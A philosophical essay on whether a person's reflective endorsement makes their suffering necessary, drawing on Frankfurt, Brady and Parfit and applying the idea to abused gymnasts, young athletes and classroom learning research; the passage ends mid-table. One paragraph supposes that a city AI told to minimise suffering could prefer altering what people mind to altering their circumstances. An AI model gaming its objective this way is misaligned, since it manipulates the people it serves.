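# First-person endorsement as a criterion for whether a person's suffering is necessary

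## What the endorsement criterion says

Under the proposed endorsement criterion, the person who suffers decides whether their suffering is necessary. Moral and legal rules often forbid only unnecessary suffering but seldom include a way to recognise it.

Suppose a city puts an automated system in charge of its cameras and emergency staff and gives it one instruction: minimise unnecessary suffering. On a Sunday morning the cameras pick up a woman at the thirty-fifth kilometre of a marathon, grey in the face and cramping, who slows to a walk and then starts running again. Two streets away a man is beating his son. The runner may well be in more pain than the boy. Nearly everyone would still want the system to leave her alone and get the boy out, so the instruction cannot simply mean "minimise pain". The word "unnecessary" has to separate the two cases, and in its everyday sense it does this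 badly. Nobody needs to run a marathon, while the father may sincerely believe that the beating is necessary for his son's character. The system needs a test of necessity, and the criterion supplies one:

> A person's suffering is necessary if, and only if, that person endorses undergoing it on reflection.

"On reflection" means that the person's approval must survive their own informed and unpressured consideration, so a passing wish or a click on an "agree" button does not count. The person considers the whole episode, including the suffering, the activity it belongs to and what comes of it. The next day, the runner will probably say that the race was worth it, cramps included, but the boy will not say that about his own episode.

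The criterion combines two claims, and either can be false without the other. The first is that suffering is necessary if the person reflectively approves of it. Critics of this claim look for people who approve of suffering they should never have had to bear, for instance because their preferences have adapted to poor options. The second is that suffering is necessary only if the person approves of it. This is a problem for anyone who cannot approve of anything, such as a baby, because read literally it implies that the sting of a baby's vaccination is unnecessary.

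"Necessary" also has an unusual meaning in this criterion, because suffering can count as necessary even if the person could have reached the same result with less pain. For example, a runner can endorse her race, including the blisters, even if better socks would have prevented them.

### Five open settings

The criterion leaves five things unspecified. Anyone who applies it has to decide each of them, and a different choice on any one can reverse the verdict.

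1. Who endorses? It could be the actual person or an idealised version of her who is calmer and better informed. The actual person can answer a question. Nobody can interview the idealised one, so somebody has to estimate what she would say, and that somebody's own values may slip into the estimate.
2. What does the person endorse? The candidates are the pain, the episode and the goal. Few runners want cramp, many accept a race that includes it, and nearly all want to finish. Endorsing the goal shows least, because a patient can want to recover and bitterly regret the treatment.
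3. When? Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry, wrote that, given the choice, she thought she would choose to have her bipolar disorder, because of what it had let her feel. Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, considers a person like her and points out that she would have dreaded the illness beforehand and wanted it gone while it lasted. The verdict depends on the date of the question.
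4. Under what conditions? The person may need to know what the suffering will be like and to have real alternatives. She may also need freedom from pressure, including pressure from a system that can shape what she approves of.
5. In what role? Endorsement might be sufficient for necessity, or required for it, or it might only be evidence of something else that makes the suffering worthwhile. The criterion as stated makes it both sufficient and required, which is the most demanding choice available.

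### Where the parts come from

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" distinguishes wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire, and the wish about which desire to act on a second-order volition. He calls a creature with no such volitions a wanton. The unwilling addict can say without contradiction that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The criterion needs this distinction. At the thirty-fifth kilometre the runner wants to stop, and if she had only first-order desires, the system should pull her off the road.

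Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, acknowledges that her view is close to Frankfurt's and bases her account of reasons on the same ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. The desire gives people a reason only if they endorse it on reflection. Whether they do depends on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, the description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living, perhaps as a mother, a believer or a runner. That helps to explain why the same cramp can be worth bearing for one person and pointless for another.

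The criterion inherits two difficulties from this idea. The first is that reflection has no obvious place to stop. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who could quietly suppress a valid will and send the money to medical research instead of a worthless nephew. The lawyer asks whether her own disapproval is a good reason to hold back and decides that only usefulness matters. She can then ask whether usefulness is a good reason to act. The second difficulty is that people's identities vary with the social world they grew up in. Korsgaard admits that this brings in some relativism, and she tries to limit it by arguing that everyone must value humanity as such. She is writing about reasons and moral obligation, and offers no rule about suffering. She also does not treat approval alone as justifying an action, because the person must also be able to will the principle behind it as a law.

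The "endorsement constraint," which comes from the liberal political philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, is the view that something can make a person's life better only if the person endorses it. A state that forces an unbeliever to pray therefore does not improve the unbeliever's life. Thomas Hurka and Richard Arneson replied that mild coercion, such as closing off worthless options, can still lead people to better lives. Another problem is that the constraint leaves open which opinion counts when someone changes his mind, such as a man who despises his army years at thirty and treasures them at sixty.

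Dworkin and Kymlicka argued that something makes a person's life better only if that person endorses it. The endorsement criterion applies their idea to suffering and makes a large addition, that suffering is necessary if the person endorses it. None of these philosophers defends the criterion in the form given above, which combines ideas they developed for other purposes.

### Minding a feeling and endorsing the episode

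Endorsing one's own suffering looks almost impossible on the philosopher Michael Brady's influential account. *Precis of Suffering and Virtue* (Brady, 2021) sums up the account in the slogan that suffering "is unpleasantness that we mind". *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue* (Brady, 2021) restates the full definition, which has two layers. An unpleasant experience consists of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring. The experience is suffering when, and only when, the person also has an occurrent desire that this unpleasant experience not be occurring. *Suffering as Experiential* (Brady, 2022) explains that an occurrent desire is active in the mind at that moment, where it directs attention, motivates action or serves as a premise in deciding what to do. A faint itch that someone scratches absent-mindedly is unpleasant, but it need not involve this second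 desire and so need not be suffering.

On Brady's definition, everyone who suffers wants the feeling to stop while they are suffering. Amy Coplan and Heather Battaly raised the case of the repentant criminal, who seems to want his remorse to continue because he thinks he deserves it. If he does, either he is not suffering, which sounds wrong, or the definition fails. Brady answers that the criminal must want the feeling to stop, because a man who called his guilt unpleasant but did not really mind it would hardly be repentant. On Brady's account, the criminal wants the unpleasantness to stop but "at a higher level" welcomes the situation in which he undergoes it.

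Minding is an attitude toward a feeling, while endorsement is an attitude toward the episode that contains it, so a person can do both at once. For example, someone swimming in a lake in January can want to be warm without wanting to get out.

The runner and the penitent endorse their suffering in different ways. The runner fits Frankfurt's pattern because she has a desire to stop but does not want to act on it. She would most likely be delighted if the cramps vanished. The penitent wants to go on minding, because remorse that did not hurt would not be the remorse he thinks he owes. His pain is constitutively necessary, since removing it would remove the thing he values, whereas the runner's pain is at most a means and perhaps only a by-product. A system that recorded only a "yes" from each of them would miss this difference, and might numb the penitent or refuse the runner a painkiller.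 On Brady's account, masochists want the pain to stop but need not want the painful experience to stop. Without that second desire they are not suffering, so the criterion does not apply to them.

Brady's definition also implies that one can relieve suffering by ending either the sensation or the desire that it stop. A reviewer of his book *Suffering and Virtue* welcomes this implication. Either can be a decent thing to do for a patient. But a system instructed to minimise suffering has an incentive to choose the second, because changing what people mind may be easier than changing what happens to them.

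Kauppinen (2019), in *The World According to Suffering*, doubts that sufferers always want their feeling to end. A mother whose child has died in an accident wants the child back, but she may not want her grief to stop at all, because she finds it the right response to the death. Brady could say that she wants the grief to end and also has a higher-order desire for it to continue. Kauppinen thinks that only Brady's theory requires the first desire, and that it does not match how grieving feels. On his own account, suffering is a change in how a person's whole situation looks to her. The situation seems to call for a change that she has no power to make, and she feels averse to it. The mother is averse to the death, so she can hate what happened and still approve of her grief. This explains most of how she can suffer without wanting her grief to end. It therefore matters a great deal whether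 the criterion requires her to endorse the loss or the grief, since she would endorse only the grief.

Brady holds that mild grief would be an inadequate response to a death, and that fitting grief must be strong enough to make the griever want it to stop. This shows fairly well that fitting grief has to hurt, but it is less clear that it shows the griever wants the hurting to stop.

Brady and Kauppinen are both experientialists, meaning they think suffering is always something a person experiences. Objectivists disagree. Jennifer Corns holds that suffering is a significant disruption of a person's agency, whether or not the person feels it, so a manager whose colleagues plot behind her back may be suffering even if she is completely content. Tyler Tate argues that the pain a child needs to grow up, such as a slap that keeps a hand away from an electrical socket, is not suffering even if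 the child minds it deeply. If Tate is right, the endorsement criterion has little use, because pain that serves a child's growth isn't suffering whether or not the child endorses it.

In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025), Brady replies that objective accounts, which define suffering as whatever undermines some objective good such as agency or flourishing, are false. On these accounts, nothing that promotes the good can be suffering. But remorse after a real wrong promotes it by driving people to apologise and make amends, and the pain of an injury promotes it by keeping their attention on the damage and making them protect it. Paul Brand tried to build a warning system that would do the same job as pain without hurting, and failed. Brady argues that remorse and pain of this kind are plainly suffering, so the objective accounts wrongly exclude them.

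Corns can answer that hunger disrupts a dangerously obese person's agency in one respect but serves it overall, so one thing can be both suffering and beneficial. Brady responds that the benefit comes from eating less, and that if a pill could remove the hunger, the person should take it. Against Tate, he appeals to grief, which people need in order to recover from a loss and which everyone would call suffering. Tate could deny that too, though doing so would conflict somewhat with common sense. The endorsement criterion fits better with the experientialists' view. The contented manager cannot approve or reject a disruption she knows nothing about, so if it counted as suffering, it would be unnecessary under the criterion merely because she was unaware of it.

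### Two rival tests

People who distrust the sufferer's verdict can instead use an objective test, under which suffering is necessary when it produces enough good, whatever the sufferer thinks of it. The vaccinated baby's pain passes this test. If beatings do children more harm than good, the suffering the father inflicts fails it, and nobody needs to ask the boy's opinion. But somebody has to judge whether a medal is worth the cramps. If they decide that the damage to the runner's knees outweighs everything she gains, her suffering counts as unnecessary even if she protests. And if benefits to other people count, suffering can qualify as necessary even when the victim completely rejects it.

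On a strict suffering-focused view, by contrast, no amount of approval redeems any suffering. Under strong negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson and Vinding describe in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics, all that matters is minimising suffering or ill-being, so the runner's cramps count as well as the boy's bruises. Hurka objects that such a view implies we should create nothing rather than a world of billions of ecstatic people in which one person has a brief toothache. Under the endorsement criterion, the judgement would belong to the person with the toothache, who would presumably accept the pain.

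Knutsson and Vinding are mainly concerned with severe suffering, which they consider so serious partly because the victim rejects it or never accepted it. They include victims who are too distressed to form a judgement or whose species cannot form one. This comes closer to the "only if" half of the criterion than anything in Korsgaard or Dworkin, but they do not add the other half, that the victim's approval would settle the matter.

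### Parfit and Nietzsche

Whether a person's endorsement can settle if their suffering is necessary depends on whether suffering is bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), holds that all suffering is bad in itself for the sufferer and also impersonally bad. By "bad" he means that facts about the suffering itself give us reason not to want it. He rejects the idea that our reasons come from what we desire, or from what we would choose if fully informed and rational. In his view, a well-informed person would choose something because there was already reason to want it. If he is right, endorsement cannot make suffering necessary. At best it is evidence that the person has noticed some good that outweighs the pain, and such evidence can mislead.

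Parfit also expected people to converge on his view once they were informed and thinking clearly, so he had to account for Nietzsche, who seems to deny it. Janaway argues that the disagreement is genuine. In *The Gay Science* Nietzsche attacks the compassionate helper who hurries to remove someone's distress while knowing nothing of "the whole inner sequence and interconnection" that gives the distress its place in that person's life. He writes that there is a "personal necessity of misfortune". The phrase closely resembles the endorsement criterion, but Nietzsche thinks the misfortune is necessary because of the growth it belongs to, and he does not say that the sufferer's approval is enough.

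Parfit can accept much of this, because something bad in itself, such as a painful operation, can be good as a means. Janaway replies that growth through suffering has a different structure, because the growth partly consists in interpreting the suffering and coming to terms with it. He draws on the philosopher G. E. Moore's distinction between a means to an end and a part of an organic whole. If the laws of nature allowed another way to reach the end, we could drop the means without losing anything of value, whereas we can't remove a part of an organic whole without losing the whole.

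Even so, Moore allows that a good whole may contain a part that is bad in itself, so Parfit can still hold that suffering is bad in itself even when it belongs to a good whole. Janaway therefore turns to an objection by Jonathan Dancy, who finds it odd to say that a part gives us reason to protect the whole but no reason to protect the part. Dancy prefers to let the value of a part change from one whole to another. Janaway thinks this at least fits Nietzsche's view, on which suffering has no fixed value of its own and we can have reason to want it when it belongs to growth.

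If Parfit is right, there is still some reason to relieve the runner's cramps after she has endorsed the race, and the city's system should keep offering relief. If Nietzsche is right, as Janaway reads him, relief may remove part of what she wanted from the race, and a system that offers it automatically acts like the meddling helper described in *The Gay Science*.

Some of the dispute comes from the choice of examples. Parfit often discusses the touch of a red-hot iron, while Nietzsche has in mind illness, loss, loneliness and risk. Bernard Reginster, an interpreter of Nietzsche, uses Beethoven's struggle to develop new musical forms, where the difficulties were part of what Beethoven was trying to do. The Nietzschean claim is much harder to believe about torture and bereavement, which, as Janaway notes, merely happen to people. Much suffering also never becomes part of any growth, because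 the person dies or breaks down first. Unlike the runner, who has a fair idea of what her next hour holds, someone in the first month of a severe illness has little idea what is coming, and only those who come through it can say later that it was worth it.

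## Athletic training: endurance athletes and gymnasts

Adults who run long distances for its own sake are about the best case for the endorsement criterion. They know roughly what a race will feel like because they have run others, nobody makes them enter, they can stop at any point, and many sign up again. If such a runner says afterwards that the race was worth the pain, it is hard to see what right anyone else has to overrule her.

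Why she wants to do it is less obvious. Ellis (2021), in *Running and the Paradox of Suffering*, rejects the usual answer that runners accept pain now for pleasure later. Later rewards such as better health are open to everyone, yet most people don't run. Ellis turns instead to the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who argued that mammals have several inborn emotional systems, each of which can drive behaviour independently. Ellis thinks that two of these, one for play and one for curiosity and exploration, which Panksepp called SEEKING, keep people running even when it gives them no pleasure, and cites an old experiment in which rats worked for the chance to run on a treadmill. On this view, running is itself the goal, and people suffer in order to do it.

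The argument against pleasure is weaker than Ellis makes it sound, since two people can be offered the same reward and care about it to different degrees. A person can also have a powerful drive without approving of it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. An inborn urge to run would therefore explain why the runner runs without showing that she endorses running.

Brady's 2019 paper on suffering in sport gets closer to endorsement. It concerns the pain that athletes willingly embrace, rather than pain that merely happens to come with sport, such as a torn hamstring that keeps an athlete out of the Olympics. Brady argues that embraced suffering is a condition of the activity's value for the athlete, much as caring is. A man who doesn't care for free jazz can recognise that it is valuable without its being of much value to him. Similarly, a marathon may be valuable in itself but would matter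 less to a particular runner if she didn't suffer in running it. Brady also thinks that embracing pain has communicative value, presumably because it shows other people how tough or committed the athlete is. He suggests, more tentatively, that evolution favoured a willingness to do painful and arduous things.

Brady quotes the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon fits this definition well because the runner could cover the same distance without running, so it is hard to say in what sense her pain is necessary.

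### The test of the less painful route

One test is to ask an athlete whether she would avoid the pain if she could get the same result without it. If she would, the pain is at most a means, and it is instrumentally necessary only if no painless route exists. If she would refuse, the pain is constitutively necessary, like the penitent's remorse.

Whether a marathon runner considers her suffering necessary depends on what counts as the same result without it. Suppose someone offers her shoes that prevent blisters, a harmless and legal pill that eliminates fatigue, and a lift to the finish line. She accepts the shoes and refuses the lift. The pill would serve her purpose if she only wants to cover forty-two kilometres on foot, but not if she wants to keep going when she badly wants to stop, because it would remove the fatigue that makes her want to stop.

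In *Taking Happiness Seriously*, Little, a philosopher and ultrarunner, describes sitting in her car the day before a 24-hour race in Ohio, dreading a forecast of heavy rain. She could see that this was odd, since she had travelled a long way to do something that would certainly hurt, yet the rain felt like suffering she had not signed up for. She also says that races mean more to her when she struggles, although she trains in the hope of suffering less, and that she has no idea why both are true. Perhaps she values overcoming difficulty on the way to a long distance, and training lets her overcome more of it. In that case she would happily give up the rain and any other discomfort unrelated to how far she can run, but she would not want a race with no difficulty. Someone who asked her only whether she endorsed "the suffering" would not learn which difficulties she values.

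The test also separates two questions that the word "necessary" combines: whether a pain is needed for a result, which is a question of fact, and whether the result is worth the pain, which is a question of value. A runner might do five hard sessions a week because she wants to finish a marathon in under three hours. She may be wrong that she needs five, and a good physiologist might be able to tell her that three would be enough. But the physiologist has no special authority on whether her goal is worth a year of sore legs. The criterion as stated lets the runner settle both questions, though she has a good claim to settle only the second.

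*Elite sport, human suffering, & the role of mindfulness* (2021), a thesis from the University of New Brunswick, contains a rival test, under which suffering becomes unnecessary when it no longer moves athletes towards their goals or when it inhibits their ability to flourish as human beings. The first condition is still a factual question, but the second does not depend on the athlete's endorsement. Many Olympic careers would probably fail this test, regardless of what the medallists thought of them.

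### The circularity objection

A runner who approves of the pain of hill sprints probably does so because she believes it is necessary for getting faster. Under the criterion, however, the pain is necessary because she approves of it. Believing the pain necessary would then make it so, and she could never be mistaken about her own training. A coach could make a useless drill necessary just by convincing her that it worked. According to this objection, endorsement cannot be what makes the pain necessary, because people can be wrong about what their training requires.

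The best reply is that "necessary" has an unusual sense in the criterion. The runner believes that the sprints are necessary as a means to her goal, whereas the criterion concerns whether the suffering is acceptable for her to undergo, so that other people have no business removing it. Her belief about what works can be her reason for approving of the suffering, and she is the one who decides whether the result is worth it, but her approval doesn't make the belief true.

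This removes the circularity, but it makes endorsement depend on facts about training. Reflective endorsement has to be informed, so approval based on a false belief about training doesn't qualify. If the sprints are useless, the athlete hasn't endorsed them in the required sense, however keen she is. So when an athlete accepts a pain purely as a means, somebody has to check the facts before her approval counts, and her approval doesn't help with checking them.

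An athlete's approval still matters when she knows the facts about her training. Two rowers may both know that a winter programme will take four seconds off their time and leave them exhausted until March, yet disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Physiology can't settle which of them is right. If a runner values the struggle itself, her approval doesn't depend on what the training achieves, so the objection that she may be wrong about that doesn't apply. The hard cases are those in which nobody knows whether a method works. An adult can reasonably endorse trying such a method, provided she knows it is a gamble.

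Letting people judge a whole episode at once can also make suffering count as necessary when they think it wasn't. An Olympic medallist might gladly live her career again but think that the daily weigh-ins did nothing for her. If someone asks her only about the career, the weigh-ins count as necessary too. It is better to ask her separately about each part that she could have done without.

### What British gymnasts believed they needed

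In British gymnastics, children often learned what was necessary from the same adults who were hurting them. UK Sport and Sport England commissioned an investigation after gymnasts described abuse to the press in 2020. *The Whyte Review* (Whyte, 2022) covers August 2008 to August 2020. Whyte received over 400 submissions. The BBC's *Gymnastics abuse* reports that 133 of them came from current and former gymnasts and that she conducted 190 interviews. More than 40% of the submissions described physically abusive behaviour, and more than half described emotional abuse. These figures can't show how common abuse was, because people with something to report had more reason to write in. Whyte thought that the vast majority of participants had had positive experiences. She looked for patterns across many independent accounts and did not rule on individual complaints.

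Some coaches weighed gymnasts daily, although weight is a poor guide to body composition, which is what sports scientists care about. Whyte called the practice "quite unnecessary" and added that gymnasts and parents believed, or had been led to believe, that it was necessary. Some gymnasts purged or dehydrated themselves to weigh less, and some still have eating disorders. Many of them presumably accepted the weigh-ins as something they had to endure to succeed. If so, the weigh-ins are an example of the useless drill in the circularity objection, and they show why the reply to that objection has to include a check on the facts. The coaches might well have failed to notice anything wrong, since Whyte thought that many of them sincerely but mistakenly believed harsh methods were needed to win medals.

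Training hours are harder to judge. Guidance for senior coaches suggested no more than 10 hours a week for children aged eight to ten and up to 25 hours for those aged 13 to 15. Whyte heard of seven- and eight-year-olds who trained for 20 hours or more, and of teenagers who regularly trained for more than 30. One national judge told her that top gymnasts could not learn the skills within the suggested hours, and that coaches, parents and gymnasts all wanted to exceed them. A former national gymnast thought that far fewer hours would have brought the same results. Practitioners from the English Institute of Sport, which provides scientific and medical support to Olympic programmes, did not accept that the best performances require more than 30 hours. But Whyte also found serious gaps in the research, so a gymnast who endorsed a 30-hour week was endorsing training with uncertain results. Almost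 nobody had told gymnasts about this uncertainty, because most parents and gymnasts did not know that any guidance existed.

Gymnasts for Change argues in the BBC's *Gymnastics abuse report again shows darker side of sport* that better welfare would not put British success at risk, because happier gymnasts would stay in the sport longer and more of them would reach their potential. That may be true, but it is a campaign group's prediction. Britain also won many medals during some of the years that Whyte criticises, which makes it harder to be sure that harshness didn't work, though it doesn't prove that it did.

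The case against abuse should not depend on whether abuse improves results. Willson, Kerr and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Athletes' Voices*, analysed written comments from current and retired members of Canadian national teams. One athlete had concluded, in agreement with the coaches, that tolerating abuse was the only way to succeed in the sport, but still wrote that no medal justified it. The criterion clearly and sensibly classes this athlete's suffering as unnecessary, even if it helped the athlete succeed.

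### What young athletes accept

In *Acceptable or Not*, Marsollier, Hauw and Crettaz von Roten (2024) surveyed 355 competitive athletes in Switzerland, France and Quebec, most of them aged 12 to 18. The athletes rated coaching behaviours, all drawn from existing work on abuse, from 1 (completely acceptable) to 6 (completely unacceptable). They rejected slaps, kicks, humiliation and being asked to train or compete while injured. They did not clearly reject being yelled at, weighed, or asked to train to exhaustion.

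The researchers published no average rating for each behaviour, but they did report how many behaviours in each category the athletes accepted on average, meaning how many they rated below the midpoint of 3.5:

| Type of behaviour (number listed) | All athletes | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact (13) | 3.53 | 4.27 | 2.63 |
| Verbal (12) | 4.47 | 5.31 | 3.46 |
| Control (9) | 4.33 | 5.37 | 3.05 |
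| Demands (12) | 4.79 | 6.08 | 3.14 |

Boys accepted almost twice as many demands as girls. The answers also varied widely. For physical contact, the standard deviation was 4.76, larger than the average, so a minority must have accepted much of a list that includes biting and punching. Some of them may have read the scale backwards.

Marsollier and colleagues classed each behaviour as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" using a one-sided test of whether its ratings were reliably above the midpoint. They classed a behaviour as unacceptable if the p-value was below 0.05, and as acceptable otherwise. This is a mistake, because failing to show that athletes reject something does not show that they accept it. Ratings leaned towards unacceptable for refusing a break during practice (p = 0.06) and shaking an athlete (p = 0.12), yet both were classed as acceptable. For training to exhaustion, the p-value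 was 0.96. The same test run in the opposite direction would give about 0.04, which is some evidence that these athletes found it acceptable, though not much when the researchers ran more than forty such tests. The evidence is far stronger for training while tired, where the reversed p-value would be below 0.01.

Even a clear result would not have shown endorsement, because the athletes were rating what coaches in general may do, and none of them had to say whether they approved of going through it themselves. The ten who gave interviews explained their ratings partly by the coach's purpose. One thought that anything aimed at improving athletes and leading them to success was acceptable, and several found behavior unacceptable when the coach meant to hurt. Young people who reason like this will accept whatever they believe is useful, and they get those beliefs mostly from their coaches.

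In 1991 the sociologists Robert Hughes and Jay Coakley named the wider set of beliefs the "sport ethic", a set of norms about what makes someone a real athlete: making sacrifices for the game, striving for distinction, playing through pain and refusing to accept limits. They were particularly interested in athletes who are praised for following these norms too far, when other rule-breakers would be punished. Athletes absorb the norms gradually from an early age, and many never question them. This is awkward for the criterion because, on Korsgaard's account, people reflect from within a practical identity, and a committed gymnast's identity may already include the rule that real athletes don't complain. She can reflect at length and still approve of her suffering, much as people can come to accept deprivation when they have known nothing else.

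The adult marathon runner has probably absorbed some of the sport ethic too, but she took up running after she had established the rest of her life. Nobody searches her luggage for food, and she can stop running without losing her friends or her education.

### How college athletes came to call it abuse

Age alone does not determine whether athletes endorse their suffering. Adams, Alexander and Dorsch (2024), in *You're made to feel like you're the crazy one*, interviewed 20 former American college athletes, 16 of them women, about how they had come to regard a head coach as emotionally abusive. Most agreed that some physical punishment was fair, and one volleyball player said that running after a bad game made sense. They objected to pain that served no athletic purpose, not to hard training as such. A soccer coach ordered 45 minutes of sprints because the team had lost a game in the first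 half. A track coach punished lateness by making athletes roll along the ground until they vomited, which one of them pointed out had nothing to do with fitness.

These athletes were using something close to the test of the less painful route, and their approval ended when they saw that the pain was achieving nothing. They also judged by how frightened they were, whether the coach treated them as people, and how the coach compared with others they had known. An athlete who has had only one coach since the age of six, as some of the gymnasts had, cannot make that comparison.

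Adams and colleagues recruited only people who already believed a coach had abused them, so their interviews can't show how many athletes look back on the same treatment with approval. The interviews do show that an adult can stay with a coach without endorsing the treatment. One soccer player thought her coach deliberately recruited women whose families could not pay for college without a scholarship. She and her teammates put up with him because leaving would have meant giving up their degrees.

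### When the adult condemns what the child approved

Some of the gymnasts who wrote to Whyte recognised their coaches' treatment of them as abuse only after they had left the sport. One said that coaches stood on gymnasts' knees to stretch them, and that she had thought this was just part of training. Children begged their parents not to mention an injury. Another gymnast worshipped her coach and also lived in constant fear of them. Suppose a gymnast endorses all of this at ten, but says at twenty-five that nobody should have done it to her. The criterion gives opposite verdicts on the same treatment depending on which answer counts, and it does not specify how to choose between them.

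There is little reason to count the girl's answer at ten. She has had no other coach to compare hers with, has little idea of what her knees will be like at thirty, and may be afraid to say no. Her approval is sincere, but it isn't informed or free from pressure, so it is not reflective endorsement on the stricter reading.

Counting only the adult's answer gives the right result in her case, but fifteen years too late to protect her. It also gives strange results in other cases. *Navigating in the Gray Area of Coach-Athlete Relationships in Sports* (Marsollier and Hauw, 2022) follows a Canadian boxer who at first accepted her coach's mistreatment, then began to question it, and after five years stood up to him and left. The paper also mentions Max Verstappen, the Formula One champion, who lists his father's harsh and disrespectful treatment of him as a boy among the reasons for his success.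 If he endorses that treatment, the criterion counts his suffering as necessary, while another boy who was treated the same way and never won anything would probably call it cruelty. A father can't know in advance which of the two he is raising. Champions are also unreliable judges of what made them champions, partly because people tend to place more value on what they have struggled for. Verstappen's remark is a claim about what caused his success, and he could believe it while still wishing his father had been kinder.

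Insisting on the strict conditions, which a ten-year-old cannot meet, also gives the wrong result. As with the baby's vaccination, the criterion would then make all suffering in children's sport unnecessary, including the aching legs of a girl who loves her gym and would be outraged if someone sent her home.

A more promising choice is to ask what she would probably say as a well-informed adult. Nobody can interview that adult yet, but a coach or governing body could ask the thousands of former gymnasts who have been through similar training. Their answers would be most useful if they came from everyone who had trained in a given programme, including those who quit at eleven and those who remember it fondly. Whyte's call for evidence could not produce such a sample, but it did find a former elite gymnast who had wanted to train and compete while injured. Her coach refused and changed her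 programme so that she could recover, and years later she spoke very positively of how the coach had handled it. The coach had correctly guessed that she would endorse as an adult a decision she had opposed as a child.

Guesses of this kind need a safeguard, because the person guessing usually wants the medal too. An obvious one is to give a child's "no" more weight than her "yes". A girl who is crying in the splits should be able to stop, even if she said that morning that she wanted to go to the Olympics. If she begs to train on a fractured wrist, her parents and a doctor who does not answer to the coach should decide. The ordinary soreness of practice needs no special permission as long as she is free to leave and adults have good reason to think it does her no harm.

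This is a reasonable way to run a gym, but it protects the child by giving up much of the criterion. Her approval is no longer sufficient, and for mild discomfort it is no longer strictly required. Adults mostly decide for her by judging the facts and trying to anticipate what she will later value. Her own endorsement can gradually replace their judgment as she learns what the training does to her, sees how other people train and becomes able to quit.

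## Hard learning: students who misjudge what helps them

A coach should stop when a gymnast is crying in the splits, but a teacher who gave out the answer whenever a student got frustrated would teach very little. Frustration over a physics problem is minor compared with what the gymnasts went through, though a student who minds being stuck does suffer a little in Brady's sense. Classrooms are useful for examining the endorsement criterion because researchers can check a student's judgment by asking how much she thinks she has learned and then testing her.

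Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard for *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019). In the twelfth week of each course, the researchers randomly split the class between two rooms for two 90-minute meetings. In the first meeting, on static equilibrium, half the students heard a polished lecture while the other half worked on the same problems in small groups. In the second, on fluids, the two halves swapped methods. Everyone got the same slides, handouts and worked solutions, so the main difference was whether students tried each problem before the instructor solved it. At the end of each meeting, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the course materials.

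Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active lesson than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A typical student from the active lesson would outscore about two-thirds of those who heard the lecture, but would rate her own learning lower than about 70% of them rated theirs. Students also preferred the idea of lectures for all their physics classes.

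The researchers think that students mistook a smooth lesson for an effective one. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active lessons disjointed, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who knew more physics beforehand were somewhat better at judging how much they had learned. This is a difficulty for the criterion, since it is usually beginners who have to decide whether a difficult method is worth it.

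Even so, the students in the active lessons generally thought they had learned something. If someone had asked them only whether the frustrating lesson was worthwhile, many would probably have said yes, and they would have been right. They misjudged how it compared with the lecture, and the criterion doesn't specify what a person should compare an episode with when deciding whether to endorse it.

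Students often make this mistake, but not always. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a similar crossover trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had already finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning.

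### Which difficulties help

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow people down while they practise but help them remember and use what they practised. Examples include testing oneself instead of rereading, leaving gaps between study sessions, and interleaving (mixing different kinds of problem). *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of the psychology of learning, explains that all three make people think more deeply about the material. Someone who returns to a topic after a week notices that she has half forgotten it and has to work to recover it. In a mixed set of problems, she has to work out what kind of problem she is facing instead of repeating the method she used a minute ago.

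Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, compared homework that mixed problems from different topics with homework that grouped them by topic. Students did the homework three times a week for eight weeks of a university course, then took two surprise tests containing new and harder problems. The median improvement from mixing was 50% on the first test and 125% on the second. Students still tended to rate the mixed homework as more difficult and believed they had learned less from it.

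Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction*, warn that teachers and parents share students' illusions about what helps them learn, so a teacher's opinion that a lesson went well is also weak evidence. Many difficulties are also useless. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, notes that having to produce an answer helps only if the learner has the knowledge and cues to succeed. For example, a student who can't read the notation gains nothing from looking at it for another hour.

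"Productive failure", an idea from the learning scientist Manu Kapur, seems to contradict this, because students are supposed to fail at first. In his 2014 paper on learning mathematics, some ninth-grade pupils tried to invent a way to measure footballers' consistency before they were taught about standard deviation. Others had the lesson first and then solved problems. Both groups learned the procedure well, but the pupils who had struggled first understood the concept better and applied it better to new problems. The usual explanation is that trying first makes pupils use what they already know and shows them its limits, so they notice what the teacher's method does that theirs didn't.

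The failure is productive only because a lesson follows it, and only if pupils know enough to make a serious attempt. In a second study, Kapur had some pupils examine other people's failed attempts instead of making their own. These pupils also did better than those who were taught first, but no better than those who had struggled themselves. Pupils can therefore get some of the benefit without failing themselves.

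### Practising with AI

An AI tutor can remove nearly all of the struggle if the student asks it to. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared two versions of such a tutor in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, they practised with only their books and notes, with a chatbot called GPT Base, or with GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Then everyone took an exam without help.

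The table gives scores out of 100. The figures for the two AI groups are the average for pupils without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
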